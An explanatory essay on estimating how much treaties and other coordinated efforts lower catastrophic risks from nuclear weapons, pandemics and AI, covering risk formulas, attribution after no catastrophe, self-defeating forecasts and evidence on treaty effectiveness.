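# Estimating the chance that coordinated efforts avert a catastrophic technology risk

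## What the estimate measures

A coordinated effort is deliberate action by several organisations or states to lower the chance of one catastrophe from a dangerous technology. Examples include treaties on nuclear weapons, agreed rules for work with deadly pathogens, and precautions that governments, companies or scientists take in parallel without signing anything. Estimating the chance that such an effort succeeds usually means putting a probability on an event with no precedent, such as a nuclear war that kills tens of millions of people or the loss of control over an advanced AI system. Analysts draw on historical records, models and expert judgement. The arithmetic is simple, and much of the difficulty lies in defining what the probability refers to.

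In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked nuclear specialists and forecasters about a crisis communications network that would link the leaders of every nuclear-armed state over lines built to withstand physical damage and cyberattack. The success of such a network could mean that the states adopt it, that it works as its designers intended, or that it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

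Adoption can be a large obstacle by itself. In November 2026 Britain's defence secretary, Wes Streeting, called for direct channels between the British and Russian militaries to lower the risk of miscalculation. London had already tried to restore contact with senior defence officials in Moscow and had been rebuffed, according to Anews' *London, Moscow need new backchannel to prevent ‘miscalculation,’ says UK defense chief* (2026).

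A channel can also exist and still fail. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary used a special hotline to call his counterpart in Beijing, Wei Fenghe. Wei declined the call, as China's Defence Ministry publicly confirmed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. Fortune (2023) attributed the refusal to a difference in outlook. American commanders see a hotline as a way to defuse flare-ups. China's political leaders decide by slow consultation, leave no room for rival generals to talk in real time, and suspect that Washington wants the line so it can talk its way out of the consequences of its own provocations.

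The United States and Russia both run risk reduction centres around the clock, and the centres worked as designed on at least one occasion. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* recounts that on 11 September 2001 American officials used theirs to reassure the Kremlin that the US defensive posture was not aimed at Russia. Nobody knows whether Moscow would have misread the American alert without the message, let alone whether a misreading would have led to war.

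### The quantities and the formula

The baseline risk is the chance that the catastrophe happens by a stated date without the effort. The residual risk is the chance that it happens by the same date with the effort. The relative risk reduction is the share of the baseline risk that the effort removes, so a fall from 10% to 5% is a reduction of 50%. The absolute reduction in that case is 5 percentage points, but the same relative reduction from a baseline of 1% is only half a percentage point. The adoption probability is the chance that the parties put the measure into practice.

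The residual risk has to account for both whether the measure works as intended and whether that prevents the catastrophe. Suppose the baseline risk is 10%. If leaders answer the hotline in only half of the crises that would otherwise end in catastrophe, and a conversation always calms those crises, the residual risk is 5%. It is also 5% if they always answer but the conversation calms only half of the crises.

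A baseline risk assumes that all the other precautions stay in place. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of how researchers have quantified threats to civilisation, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) generally assume "business as usual", meaning that people keep reducing a risk about as much as they did when it was assessed. They suspect this assumption overstates future danger because it leaves out new technology and new forms of governance, but they add that economic development can also make global systems more fragile.

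With these quantities in hand, the overall risk is an average over the two possibilities:

overall risk = adoption probability × residual risk + (1 − adoption probability) × baseline risk

Suppose the baseline risk is 10%, the residual risk is 5% and the adoption probability is 15%, the median expert's figure for the crisis network in the survey by Williams and colleagues. The overall risk is then 0.15 × 5% + 0.85 × 10% = 9.25%. A measure that would halve the risk if adopted therefore lowers the overall risk by only 0.75 percentage points. Raising the adoption probability to 35% would lower it by another full point. Cutting the residual risk to zero while adoption stayed at 15% would lower it by only another 0.75 points.

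The difference between the two risks must come from the measure itself. Williams and colleagues told their participants to ignore whatever the measure's adoption would reveal about the state of the world. For example, an arms control agreement between the United States and Russia might lower the risk by limiting the available weapons, and it would also be a sign that relations had improved. Only the reduction in risk from the limits counts as an effect of the agreement.

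Ignoring the difference can distort the sum badly. Suppose relations are equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and the baseline risk is 2% if they are friendly and 18% if they are hostile, which averages 10%. The measure would halve the risk in either case, but states adopt it only when relations are friendly. The overall risk is then half of 1% plus half of 18%, or 9.5%. Someone who put the averages (a baseline of 10%, a residual of 5%, an adoption probability of 50%) into the formula would get 7.5%. Someone who compared adopters with non-adopters would find risks of 1% and 18% and credit the measure with a 94% reduction. The remedy is to apply the formula to the friendly and hostile cases separately and then average the results.

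### Credit when nothing happens

Now suppose the states do adopt the hotline, with the baseline at 10% and the residual at 5%. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley explain figures like these by imagining an enormous set of worlds that resemble ours and differ only in the things we are unsure of. Each kind of world appears as often as the evidence warrants. In 90 of every 100 worlds, there is no catastrophe with or without the hotline. In 5 the hotline averts a catastrophe, and in the other 5 the catastrophe happens anyway.

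| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will the world escape the catastrophe? | 95 in 100, or 95% |
| Will the effort avert a catastrophe? | 5 in 100, or 5% |
| If a catastrophe would otherwise have come, will the effort avert it? | 5 in 10, or 50% |
| If no catastrophe has come, did the effort make the difference? | 5 in 95, or about 5.3% |

If coordinated efforts cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, an enthusiast could correctly report a 95% chance that no catastrophe occurs, and a sceptic could correctly report a 5% chance that the efforts avert one. The relative risk reduction is 50%. When the date has passed and people ask whether the effort was worth it, they tend to want the probability that it averted a catastrophe, given that none occurred. This is (b − r) / (1 − r), where b is the baseline risk and r is the residual risk, or about 5.3% in this example.

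Inferring credit from two risks in this way requires two assumptions, which *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) sets out in a general proof. The first is exogeneity, which means that whatever leads states to adopt the measure must not also affect the danger, as friendly relations did above. The second is monotonicity, which here means that the effort never causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. According to the paper, writers on attribution rarely state either assumption.

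Monotonicity may not hold for every measure. Among the experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed, 8% thought that ending the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons would raise the risk of catastrophe, arguing that it would slow the American response in a crisis and make deterrence less credible. Suppose, then, that a hotline averts 7 catastrophes in a hundred worlds and causes 2 new ones through garbled messages. The residual risk is still 5%, but the hotline saved 7 of the 95 surviving worlds, or 7.4%. At the extreme, it would avert all 10 catastrophes and cause 5 others, and the share would be 10.5%. So 5.3% is the minimum share, and with these risks the maximum is not very high either.

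Survival is weak evidence that an effort worked. An observer might think it equally likely that a hotline halves a 10% risk of catastrophe in each period or that it does nothing. A period without a catastrophe is 95% likely if the hotline works and 90% likely if it doesn't, so living through one should raise the observer's probability that it works from 50% to about 51.4%. Reaching 95% would take 55 such periods in a row, or 1,100 years if each lasts twenty years, assuming that each period carries the same risk independently of the others.

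Real data on war give a less extreme version of the same result. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) uses a model in which the underlying rate of war never changes to simulate how long the pattern since 1945, with a new large war every 12.8 years on average, would have to continue before it stood out from chance. It would take about another hundred years. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, cites similar findings that wars occur at long intervals, so a few decades of relative peace are not statistically significant. It also quotes an earlier writer who, when a new war had just begun, took nearly forty years of peace as a clear sign that wars were becoming rarer.

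None of this counts against the hotline, but an analyst who wants to know whether it works should look at something other than the absence of war. The unanswered call of 2023 is probably more informative about that line than a quiet decade would be.

### Where the numbers come from, and who wants them

The review by Beard and colleagues covers 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rates each method for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and practical value. The simplest method, projecting past frequencies forward, is easy to use, but the reviewers rate it low on everything else. For example, an asteroid strike with a true probability of 0.004 a year has a 67% chance of being absent from a century of records, so a plain count would probably suggest no risk unless the analyst also counted near misses. Models break a catastrophe into steps and combine the probabilities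 of the steps. They make the reasoning visible, but their results can still differ widely. Two estimates of the pandemic risk from laboratory research on influenza used the same simple model and differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Other estimates rely on expert judgement. Of 66 sources, 45% rested at least partly on someone's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument, including every source on artificial intelligence. The reviewers would like to see more structured procedures such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons and answer again. Forecasting tournaments score people on questions that resolve soon and give more weight to those with the best records, known as superforecasters, but the superforecasters' advantage shrank markedly on questions more than twelve months ahead.

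No method was best overall, and each did poorly on at least one criterion. The reviewers found no cases of superforecasters being used to predict human extinction. Since then, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 forecasters about catastrophe and extinction in a 2022 tournament, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) ran a pilot study of whether forecasting can help reduce the likelihood and consequences of nuclear war.

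These methods mostly estimate how likely a hazard is. Judging a coordinated effort also requires estimates of how likely it is to be adopted and what fraction of the risk it would then remove, and each estimate adds its own errors. How much the errors matter depends on the use. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that weighing costs against benefits requires an accurate probability, while setting priorities requires only a ranking. Getting different groups to work together may require only an upper or lower bound that they can all accept. Rowe and Beard warn against reusing a figure for a different purpose, since a number produced to draw attention to a problem may be a poor guide to spending.

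Governments make the most demanding use of the estimate. Shulman and Thornley consider a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They suppose that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine Americans, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. The benefit exceeds the cost, and the package would still break even at a reduction of roughly 0.06 points. But the 0.1-point figure is a judgement and isn't derived from a model. Shulman and Thornley defend it as a low bar, since the measures would need to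 prevent a catastrophe in only one world in a thousand.

A funder wants to know what its money would change, which is often the probability that a policy is adopted. Williams and colleagues therefore asked how much $500 million for a nonprofit campaign would raise that probability for each policy. People choosing what to work on often need less information. Suppose someone is choosing between two campaigns against the same 10% risk. One promotes a measure that would halve the risk but has a 4% chance of adoption, for an expected reduction of 0.2 percentage points. The other promotes a measure that would cut the risk by a tenth and has a 60% chance of adoption, for an expected reduction of 0.6 points. If their help would raise either chance by the same proportion, the second campaign is the better choice, even if the true baseline risk is 2%.

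## Stating the question and allowing for how people will respond

Two people can give different figures for the same danger without disagreeing if they are answering different questions. Aird (2020), who gathered published estimates of existential risk into a public database, warned that it is often hard to tell what someone was estimating or what they had assumed. A complete question specifies how much harm counts as the catastrophe, by what date, which actions make up the effort, what event counts as adopting it, and what the world would be like without it.

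### The harm and the deadline

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. In an interview that Aird quotes, Ord put the chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next century at 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2%. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% existential risk from full-scale nuclear war. A treaty that made such a war impossible would therefore lower the chance of war by 5 percentage points and the existential risk by 0.1 percentage points. Food stockpiles for survivors would not change the chance of war, but they could still lower the existential risk.

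Estimates for AI vary in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, but only a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by then, even if AI progress is rapid.

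A simpler mistake is to compare estimates without adjusting for the different periods they cover. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction over the next five centuries at perhaps 30%. If the risk is the same in every century, that is about 7% per century, which is lower than Ord's figure of about 17% for all existential risk over one century.

How beneficial a delay appears also depends on the deadline in the question. Suppose a dangerous technology would arrive in 2035 and carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year from then on, but a treaty postpones its arrival to 2045. The chance of catastrophe by 2050 is 14% without the treaty and 4.9% with it, a relative reduction of 65%. By 2100 the chances are 48% and 42.5%, a relative reduction of only about 11%. Supporters of a delay usually hope that people will use the extra ten years to make the technology safer. If so, they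 should say how much lower the yearly risk would be after 2045, because an early deadline makes the treaty look good even if nobody uses the extra time.

### The effort and its adoption

People who worry about a danger tend to act on it in several ways at once, so it can be unclear which actions an estimate covers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI systems working against humans at about 5%, and at about 10% without additional intervention by longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. Their intervention would then halve the risk. But Aird could not tell whether the 10% assumed that longtermists do no more than they already do or that they do nothing, and added that Shah may not have meant the remarks very literally. Shah later seems to have moved to about 9% and 15%. Whether the estimated effect of longtermists grew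 or shrank depends on the measure, because the absolute reduction rose from 5 to 6 percentage points while the relative reduction fell from 50% to 40%.

The effect of a treaty also depends on what people would do without it. Suppose the risk is 10% if nobody acts, 5% under a treaty, and 7% if the treaty fails and companies adopt voluntary safeguards instead. If companies are certain to adopt those safeguards when the treaty fails, the treaty lowers the risk from 7% to 5%, a relative reduction of 29%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some LEAP forecasters expected governments to be slow to restrict AI, partly because voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of state action.

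The same survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company had to disable both models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called it the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

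This did not settle the LEAP question, which was about stopping a release, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, three days before the order. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. By then OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It opened them to the public on 9 July. Whether governments "restricted" AI in June therefore depends on how the question is worded.

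| What counts as adoption | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A government order blocks a model's first public release | No, the model was already public | No, the government made a request |
| A government order takes a model away from its users | Yes | No |
| A government causes a delay in a model's first public release | No | Yes |

Events in June 2026 gave a great deal of evidence about whether governments are willing to intervene at all, but none of it counted under the LEAP question. The strict wording is still useful if the worry is that a model could do serious damage within days of its release, because an order that arrives three days later may be too late.

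The wording used to report a forecast can also change its meaning. An earlier LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the experts had forecast a share of votes, which is different from a probability. For example, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. By 2 December 2025 the institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

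A panellist's probability that an event will happen can differ a lot from their best forecast of the share of the panel who will say it happened. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to say it happened if it does and 10% to say so if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, which is the best answer under a scoring rule that penalises squared errors, as LEAP's did. The best answer is 10% under a rule that penalises errors in proportion to their size.

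Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, told Bouchard that the format lets the institute reward accurate answers. That is an advantage, since anyone can count votes even though nobody will be able to look up in 2030 whether progress was "rapid". But an expected vote share reliably equals a probability only if the panel will be both unanimous and right.

### What "business as usual" means

"Business as usual" has at least three meanings. It can mean frozen effort, which is roughly what Beard and colleagues assume; current trends, where effort keeps growing or shrinking at its recent pace; or expected responses, where people react to the danger as they probably will, including in ways they have not yet begun. Suppose the risk of some catastrophe is 20% with frozen effort, 14% on current trends and 10% with expected responses, and a proposed agreement would reduce it to 8% in every case.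 The relative reduction is then 60%, 43% or 20%, respectively.

Ord's one-in-six estimate of total existential risk over the next hundred years already allows for humanity making substantial efforts as the risks escalate. According to *The Precipice*, the figure would have been substantially higher if it had assumed business as usual, with concern and resources frozen at today's levels. Ord compares this to Russian roulette, where we were heading for a game with two bullets in the gun but Ord expects us to take one out before it is time to pull the trigger. Two bullets in six chambers would put the business-as-usual risk at about one in three. The book offers this as an image and doesn't derive it separately, so it is best read as "roughly double" the one-in-six estimate. Ord adds that there might just be time to remove the last bullet as well.

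These are Ord's estimates for some of the individual risks, with the changes he described in his February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance over 100 years | Change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
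| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 | Not discussed |

Unforeseen human-made risks (1 in 30) and other human-made risks such as nanotechnology (1 in 50) account for most of the rest of the one in six. Ord rounded the numbers, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and said in 2024 that none had changed much. In a later interview with The Generalist, he still put the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe this century at roughly one in six.

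People often take a figure like Ord's and multiply it by the effect of the measure they favour, which counts part of the benefit twice. Suppose the 10% for AI already includes a 30% chance of a treaty that would halve the risk. Rearranging the formula for overall risk gives

baseline risk = all-things-considered risk / (1 − adoption probability × relative risk reduction)

The baseline is then 10% / 0.85, or 11.8%, and the residual risk is 5.9%. Making the treaty certain would lower the risk from 10% to 5.9%. Simply halving the 10% would give 5% and overstate the gain by nearly a percentage point. The error grows with the chance that people would adopt the treaty anyway. If that chance were 90%, the risk with the treaty would be 9.1%, and making it certain would lower the overall risk by less than one percentage point.

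### Learning of a measure and causing it

In the same talk, Ord gave two reasons why existential risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were running well below the worst of the standard scenarios, partly because people had responded to the threat. Scientists had also narrowed their estimates of how much warming a given amount of carbon produces, and so discovered that extreme warming was less likely than they had feared. The second reason reflected better knowledge of the risk rather than action to reduce it.

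News of a treaty can do both at once. In the earlier example, states adopted a measure only when relations were friendly, which made the measure look better than it was. If states instead sign treaties when they are frightened, the treaties will look worse than they are. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how badly they needed one.

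Suppose relations between two states are equally likely to be calm or tense. The baseline risk is 4% when relations are calm and 20% when they are tense. A treaty would halve the risk in either case. The states sign it 20% of the time when relations are calm and 80% when they are tense.

| Question | Risk |
|---|---|
| What is the risk before we know whether they will sign? | 7.8% |
| What is it if we learn that they have signed? | 8.4% |
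| What is it if we learn that they have not? | 7.2% |
| What would it be if we caused them to sign, however relations stood? | 6% |
| What would it be if we kept them from signing? | 12% |

The treaty halves the risk, but the risk is higher where states have signed it, so a researcher who compared signatories with non-signatories would conclude that the treaty does harm. The learned figures are still right for some purposes. A family deciding whether to leave the capital should use 8.4%, because it needs to know how dangerous the world is now that the treaty exists. A foundation deciding whether to campaign for the treaty needs to know what signing would change, so it should compare 6% with 12%.

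Small changes of wording separate these questions, and even careful writers use both. In *The Precipice*, Ord asks how much existential risk would disappear "if you knew" that the great powers would not fight each other over the next century, and he answers about a tenth of the total, or 1.7 percentage points. But someone who knew this would also know that relations had stayed fairly good for a hundred years, which is reassuring about pandemics and AI for reasons besides the absence of war. In an interview that Aird quotes, Ord asked the causal question about climate change, imagining that we could "somehow" have the next century without it. He thought this would lower existential risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, probably more than the 0.1% that climate change poses directly, because people who now work on climate change could turn to other dangers and international tensions would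 ease.

### Do forecasters expect too little of people?

Any all-things-considered estimate needs a view of how people will react. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argued that forecasters tend to underestimate this reaction, a tendency he calls "sleepwalk bias". Marx predicted that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, and later writers predicted that the world would exhaust its resources. Schubert thinks that in most such cases catastrophe was possible but people worked to prevent it. The bias arises, he says, because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to change it, and because people confuse predictions with warnings, which describe what will happen unless someone acts. Ord's one in three is a warning in this sense, whereas his one in six is a prediction.

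One reader of Schubert's post raised a bolder version from the cartoonist Scott Adams, who holds that humanity always avoids a disaster it can see coming slowly. Adams cites mass famine, nuclear war, the exhaustion of oil and American government debt. Other readers criticized the list. Malthus predicted famine if population grew without limit, but population did not. The Cold War ended when the Soviet Union collapsed, which surprised nearly everyone and so is poor evidence of foresight. The American deficit was shrinking at the time, but the debt was still growing.

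The readers also cited disasters, including the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries, the destruction of Native American peoples and, more arguably, climate change. Schubert agreed that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster and claimed only that they do so less often than we tend to expect. Examples alone can't settle that, so testing it would require a representative sample of past warnings, with a record of what people did about each and what happened. One commenter noted how hard this would be to assemble. The sample would also omit any disaster that killed everyone, because no one would have survived to record it.

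Covid-19 is a useful test because informed people had said in advance how they thought the world would react. Ord had written in *The Precipice* that a clear and present danger would unite humanity. In Ord's later account, the unity lasted a few months before countries and parties returned to their usual quarrels. Many biosecurity specialists expected governments to overspend on preparedness for a while and then lose interest. Instead, spending against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States, and research that makes pathogens more dangerous continued more or less as before. These people had expected too much, but the world developed several vaccines within a year, when the expert consensus had been that even one would take at least two years.

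This makes it hard to justify lowering every estimate by a standard amount for sleepwalk bias. Schubert later added that sleepwalking is more likely when a catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react or when it is unclear whether it will happen at all. His other conditions include some about whether people can act once they have seen the problem. He suspected that forecasters distinguish too little between dangers that meet these conditions and those that don't. If so, they may be too pessimistic about slow and visible dangers and too optimistic about sudden ones. They would then have to correct their estimates by looking at each danger separately, including who would notice it and how much time those people would have.

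### The year 2000 problem

Y2K is one of Schubert's examples and probably the most familiar case of a predicted technological disaster that did not happen. Many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. The consultancy Gartner estimated that fixing them would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, and the United States spent roughly $100 billion. On 1 January 2000 there were scattered failures but no general breakdown.

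Programmers who had worked on the repairs concluded that they had prevented a disaster. Sceptics pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea had started late and spent comparatively little, yet had few serious problems. Many American small businesses and schools also had few serious problems, though they had not finished their repairs or, in some cases, begun them. The sceptics inferred that the baseline risk had been low all along, and that repairing most systems after they failed would have been cheaper.

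The defenders reply that these places were not really untreated. Some depended less on computers. Many used software and equipment from international suppliers, who had already corrected their products for customers in countries that took the problem seriously. Latecomers could also learn from early starters which systems were worth checking. Some of the errors that were missed were harmful. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

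The weight to give a quiet new year in less prepared countries, such as Italy and Russia, depends mainly on how far other countries' repairs protected them. An observer might start out thinking that the danger was equally likely to have been grave or slight. If it was slight, a quiet new year in those countries was 95% likely. If it was grave and they had no outside help, a quiet new year might have been 30% likely, and the observer's probability that the danger was grave should fall from 50% to 24%. If outside repairs did protect them, a quiet new year might have been 70% likely even with a grave danger, and the observer's probability should fall only to 42%. These inputs are invented, but they show why the argument has lasted so long even though the two sides agree about what happened. They disagree about what would have happened to Italy if no other country had made repairs.

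Y2K shows that governments and companies will spend enormous sums on a technical problem with a fixed date and a known remedy. But it supports Schubert only if that spending prevented a disaster. If the danger was slight, the pessimists were wrong about the computers, and their error is little evidence that forecasters underestimate how people will respond. Y2K was also unusual because few dangers have a date known decades in advance.

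### Forecasts that change the outcome

People react to forecasts as well as to dangers. Governments build dikes where experts predict floods, and may regulate a technology because experts predict it will cause a catastrophe. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* discusses how these reactions can make a high forecast too high and a low forecast too low.

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 40% if nobody reacts, and that publishing a forecast f changes it to 0.4 × (1 − 0.8f). A forecaster who announces 40% causes alarm that lowers the risk to 0.4 × 0.68, or about 27%. Announcing 27% would cause less alarm and leave the risk at about 31%. A reassuring forecast of 10% would leave it at nearly 37%. The only forecast that matches the resulting risk solves f = 0.4 × (1 − 0.8f), which gives 0.4 / 1.32, or about 30%. A forecaster who kept republishing the latest result would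 soon get close to that figure, since the next results after 31% are 30.0% and 30.4%.

A reader's comment on the essay explains why there is usually a forecast that remains accurate after people respond to it. If the actual risk is plotted against the published forecast, with both running from 0 to 100%, a curve with no jumps must somewhere meet the diagonal line on which the two are equal. The forecast at that point matches the actual risk. The same holds for any number of forecasts made together.

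There may be no accurate forecast when the response to it jumps at a threshold. Suppose a government will act if the published risk is 30% or more, which would cut the risk to 10%, and will otherwise do nothing and leave it at 40%. Every forecast of 30% or more is then too high, and every forecast below 30% is too low. The commenter regarded such cases as rare. Governments do use thresholds, but outsiders seldom know exactly where they are, so for outsiders the chance of action rises gradually with the forecast. If it rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 20% to certainty at 40%, a forecast of 28% is accurate. But forecasters could not find it by trial and error, replacing each forecast with the risk it would produce. Starting from 27%, they would get 29.5%, then 25.8%, then 31.4%, and the swings would keep growing until the forecast alternated between 10% and 40%.

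A forecaster who cares about the outcome may not want to be accurate. In the original example, announcing a 100% risk would reduce the actual risk to 8%, while an accurate forecast would leave it at 30%. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that climate scientists face this dilemma, which may explain why they are often more conservative in their papers than in the popular media. They worry that if their public forecasts allowed for society's response, they would weaken the alarm that drives it. But exaggeration works only while people believe it. If repeated false alarms halved the public's sensitivity, from 0.8 to 0.4 in the formula, the same announcement would leave the risk at 24%.

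The essay recommends conditional forecasts, which give a probability assuming people respond in a particular way. In the example, the forecaster could publish 40% if nobody responds and 8% if the response is as strong as it would be to a forecast of 100%. Publishing both figures may well change what people do, but it doesn't make either figure wrong. The essay also suggests that conditional forecasts would narrow some of the disagreement about AI, which may arise partly because some people expect strict regulation and others expect none.

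The supposition still needs careful wording because governments tend to respond most strongly when the danger looks worst. The risk if they respond strongly could therefore come out higher than the risk if they do little, as it did with the treaty. It is safer to describe the response in detail and ask what the risk would be if governments carried it out no matter how serious the danger turned out to be.

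## What the record of treaties shows

After describing a proposed treaty in detail, a forecaster can ask how often similar treaties have worked. The similar cases are a reference class, and the share that succeeded is the base rate. Any treaty belongs to several classes, though, and the forecaster has to choose among them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) quotes an example from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. In 2015 no country had ever left the eurozone, but a Greek exit could be compared with past failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. Similarly, a pact to restrain a dangerous technology can be compared with other treaties, arms control agreements and perhaps phase-outs of industrial products.

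### A review of 224 studies

The broadest class is all treaties. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, pooled research on whether treaties achieve their aims. According to Hoffman in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, they searched 11 databases and 24,096 records for studies that quantified a treaty's effects and found 224. Only 82 of these reported enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

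The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A Z-statistic of 2 means the estimate is two standard errors from zero, further than chance alone would usually put it. Z-statistics grow with both the size of the effect and the amount of data, so they are a better guide to whether a treaty had a detectable effect than to how large the effect was.

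Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties in the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security) had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The pooled studies linked it to worse human rights practices and more child labour, and found no improvement in health. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, since they face few consequences for breaking them.

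Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only design choice associated with better results. Clauses on complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement. Treaties from small negotiations also tended to do better, perhaps because large conferences have to weaken the text until everyone can accept it. Effects were largest when researchers measured them from signing, much smaller when measured from ratification, and absent when measured from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that the negotiations themselves may change behaviour. Alternatively, governments may sign when they have already begun to change their policies.

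A finding of "no measurable effect" is weak evidence about treaties meant to prevent rare disasters. The review covered 53 treaties in six fields, so an even split would give security only about nine. It also left out treaties between just two countries, including the main nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. The team's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists outcomes such as health, economic growth and trade flows, which researchers can measure every year in most countries. Such data would barely show the effect of a treaty that halved the yearly chance of a great war.

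Advocates of arms control, by contrast, often assume that it has worked in the past. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes this assumption but concedes that it may be wrong. It cites critics who think arms control cannot change conflicting interests, or can make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power. The pooled results do not settle that dispute.

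More than 250,000 treaties exist, so the 53 are about one in 5,000. Poirier acknowledges in *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) that too few have been evaluated to know whether treaties in general serve their purpose. The rest may well differ, since many are routine agreements on matters such as air routes and double taxation, which governments may keep simply because doing so is easy. Their success would be weak evidence that a treaty asking a state to give up a weapon would work.

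Countries also choose which treaties to join, which can bias these studies. *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks, 2016) tested whether the usual statistical methods correct for this. It added a variable for membership of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor, the GATT, to 94 regressions from 16 published studies of outcomes with little or no connection to trade, such as torture and literacy. Membership had a statistically significant "effect" in about 34% of the regressions, compared with the 10% or so expected by chance. Membership of a treaty on trade in endangered species appeared to have similarly implausible effects.

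That result came six years before the review by Hoffman and colleagues, but it casts some doubt on the one field where they found that treaties succeed. They credit the GATT with reducing child labour and easing migration, and the placebo test gives reason to doubt effects on such distant outcomes. The test does not show whether trade treaties increase trade, because Chaudoin and colleagues excluded trade outcomes.

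Chaudoin and colleagues expect selection bias to make treaties look more effective than they are in most cases, since countries that would comply anyway are the most likely to join. If so, the null results in the other five fields are even more discouraging. But if repressive governments join for show, a human rights treaty will look less effective than it is. The Convention on the Rights of the Child is especially hard to judge because every UN member except the United States has ratified it, which leaves almost no countries for comparison. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child on child mortality and vaccination rates* cites earlier work that found a weak benefit for measles vaccination, and notes that results for human rights treaties vary with the treaty and the method. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can attract the countries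 most willing to comply and still change what they do.

### The Montreal Protocol

A treaty can succeed even in a field where treaties have had no effect on average. The most famous example is the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to the protocol, which limits CFCs. Every country has since ratified it, and the parties have amended it nine times to cover new substances and change deadlines, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. Most production of these chemicals has stopped.

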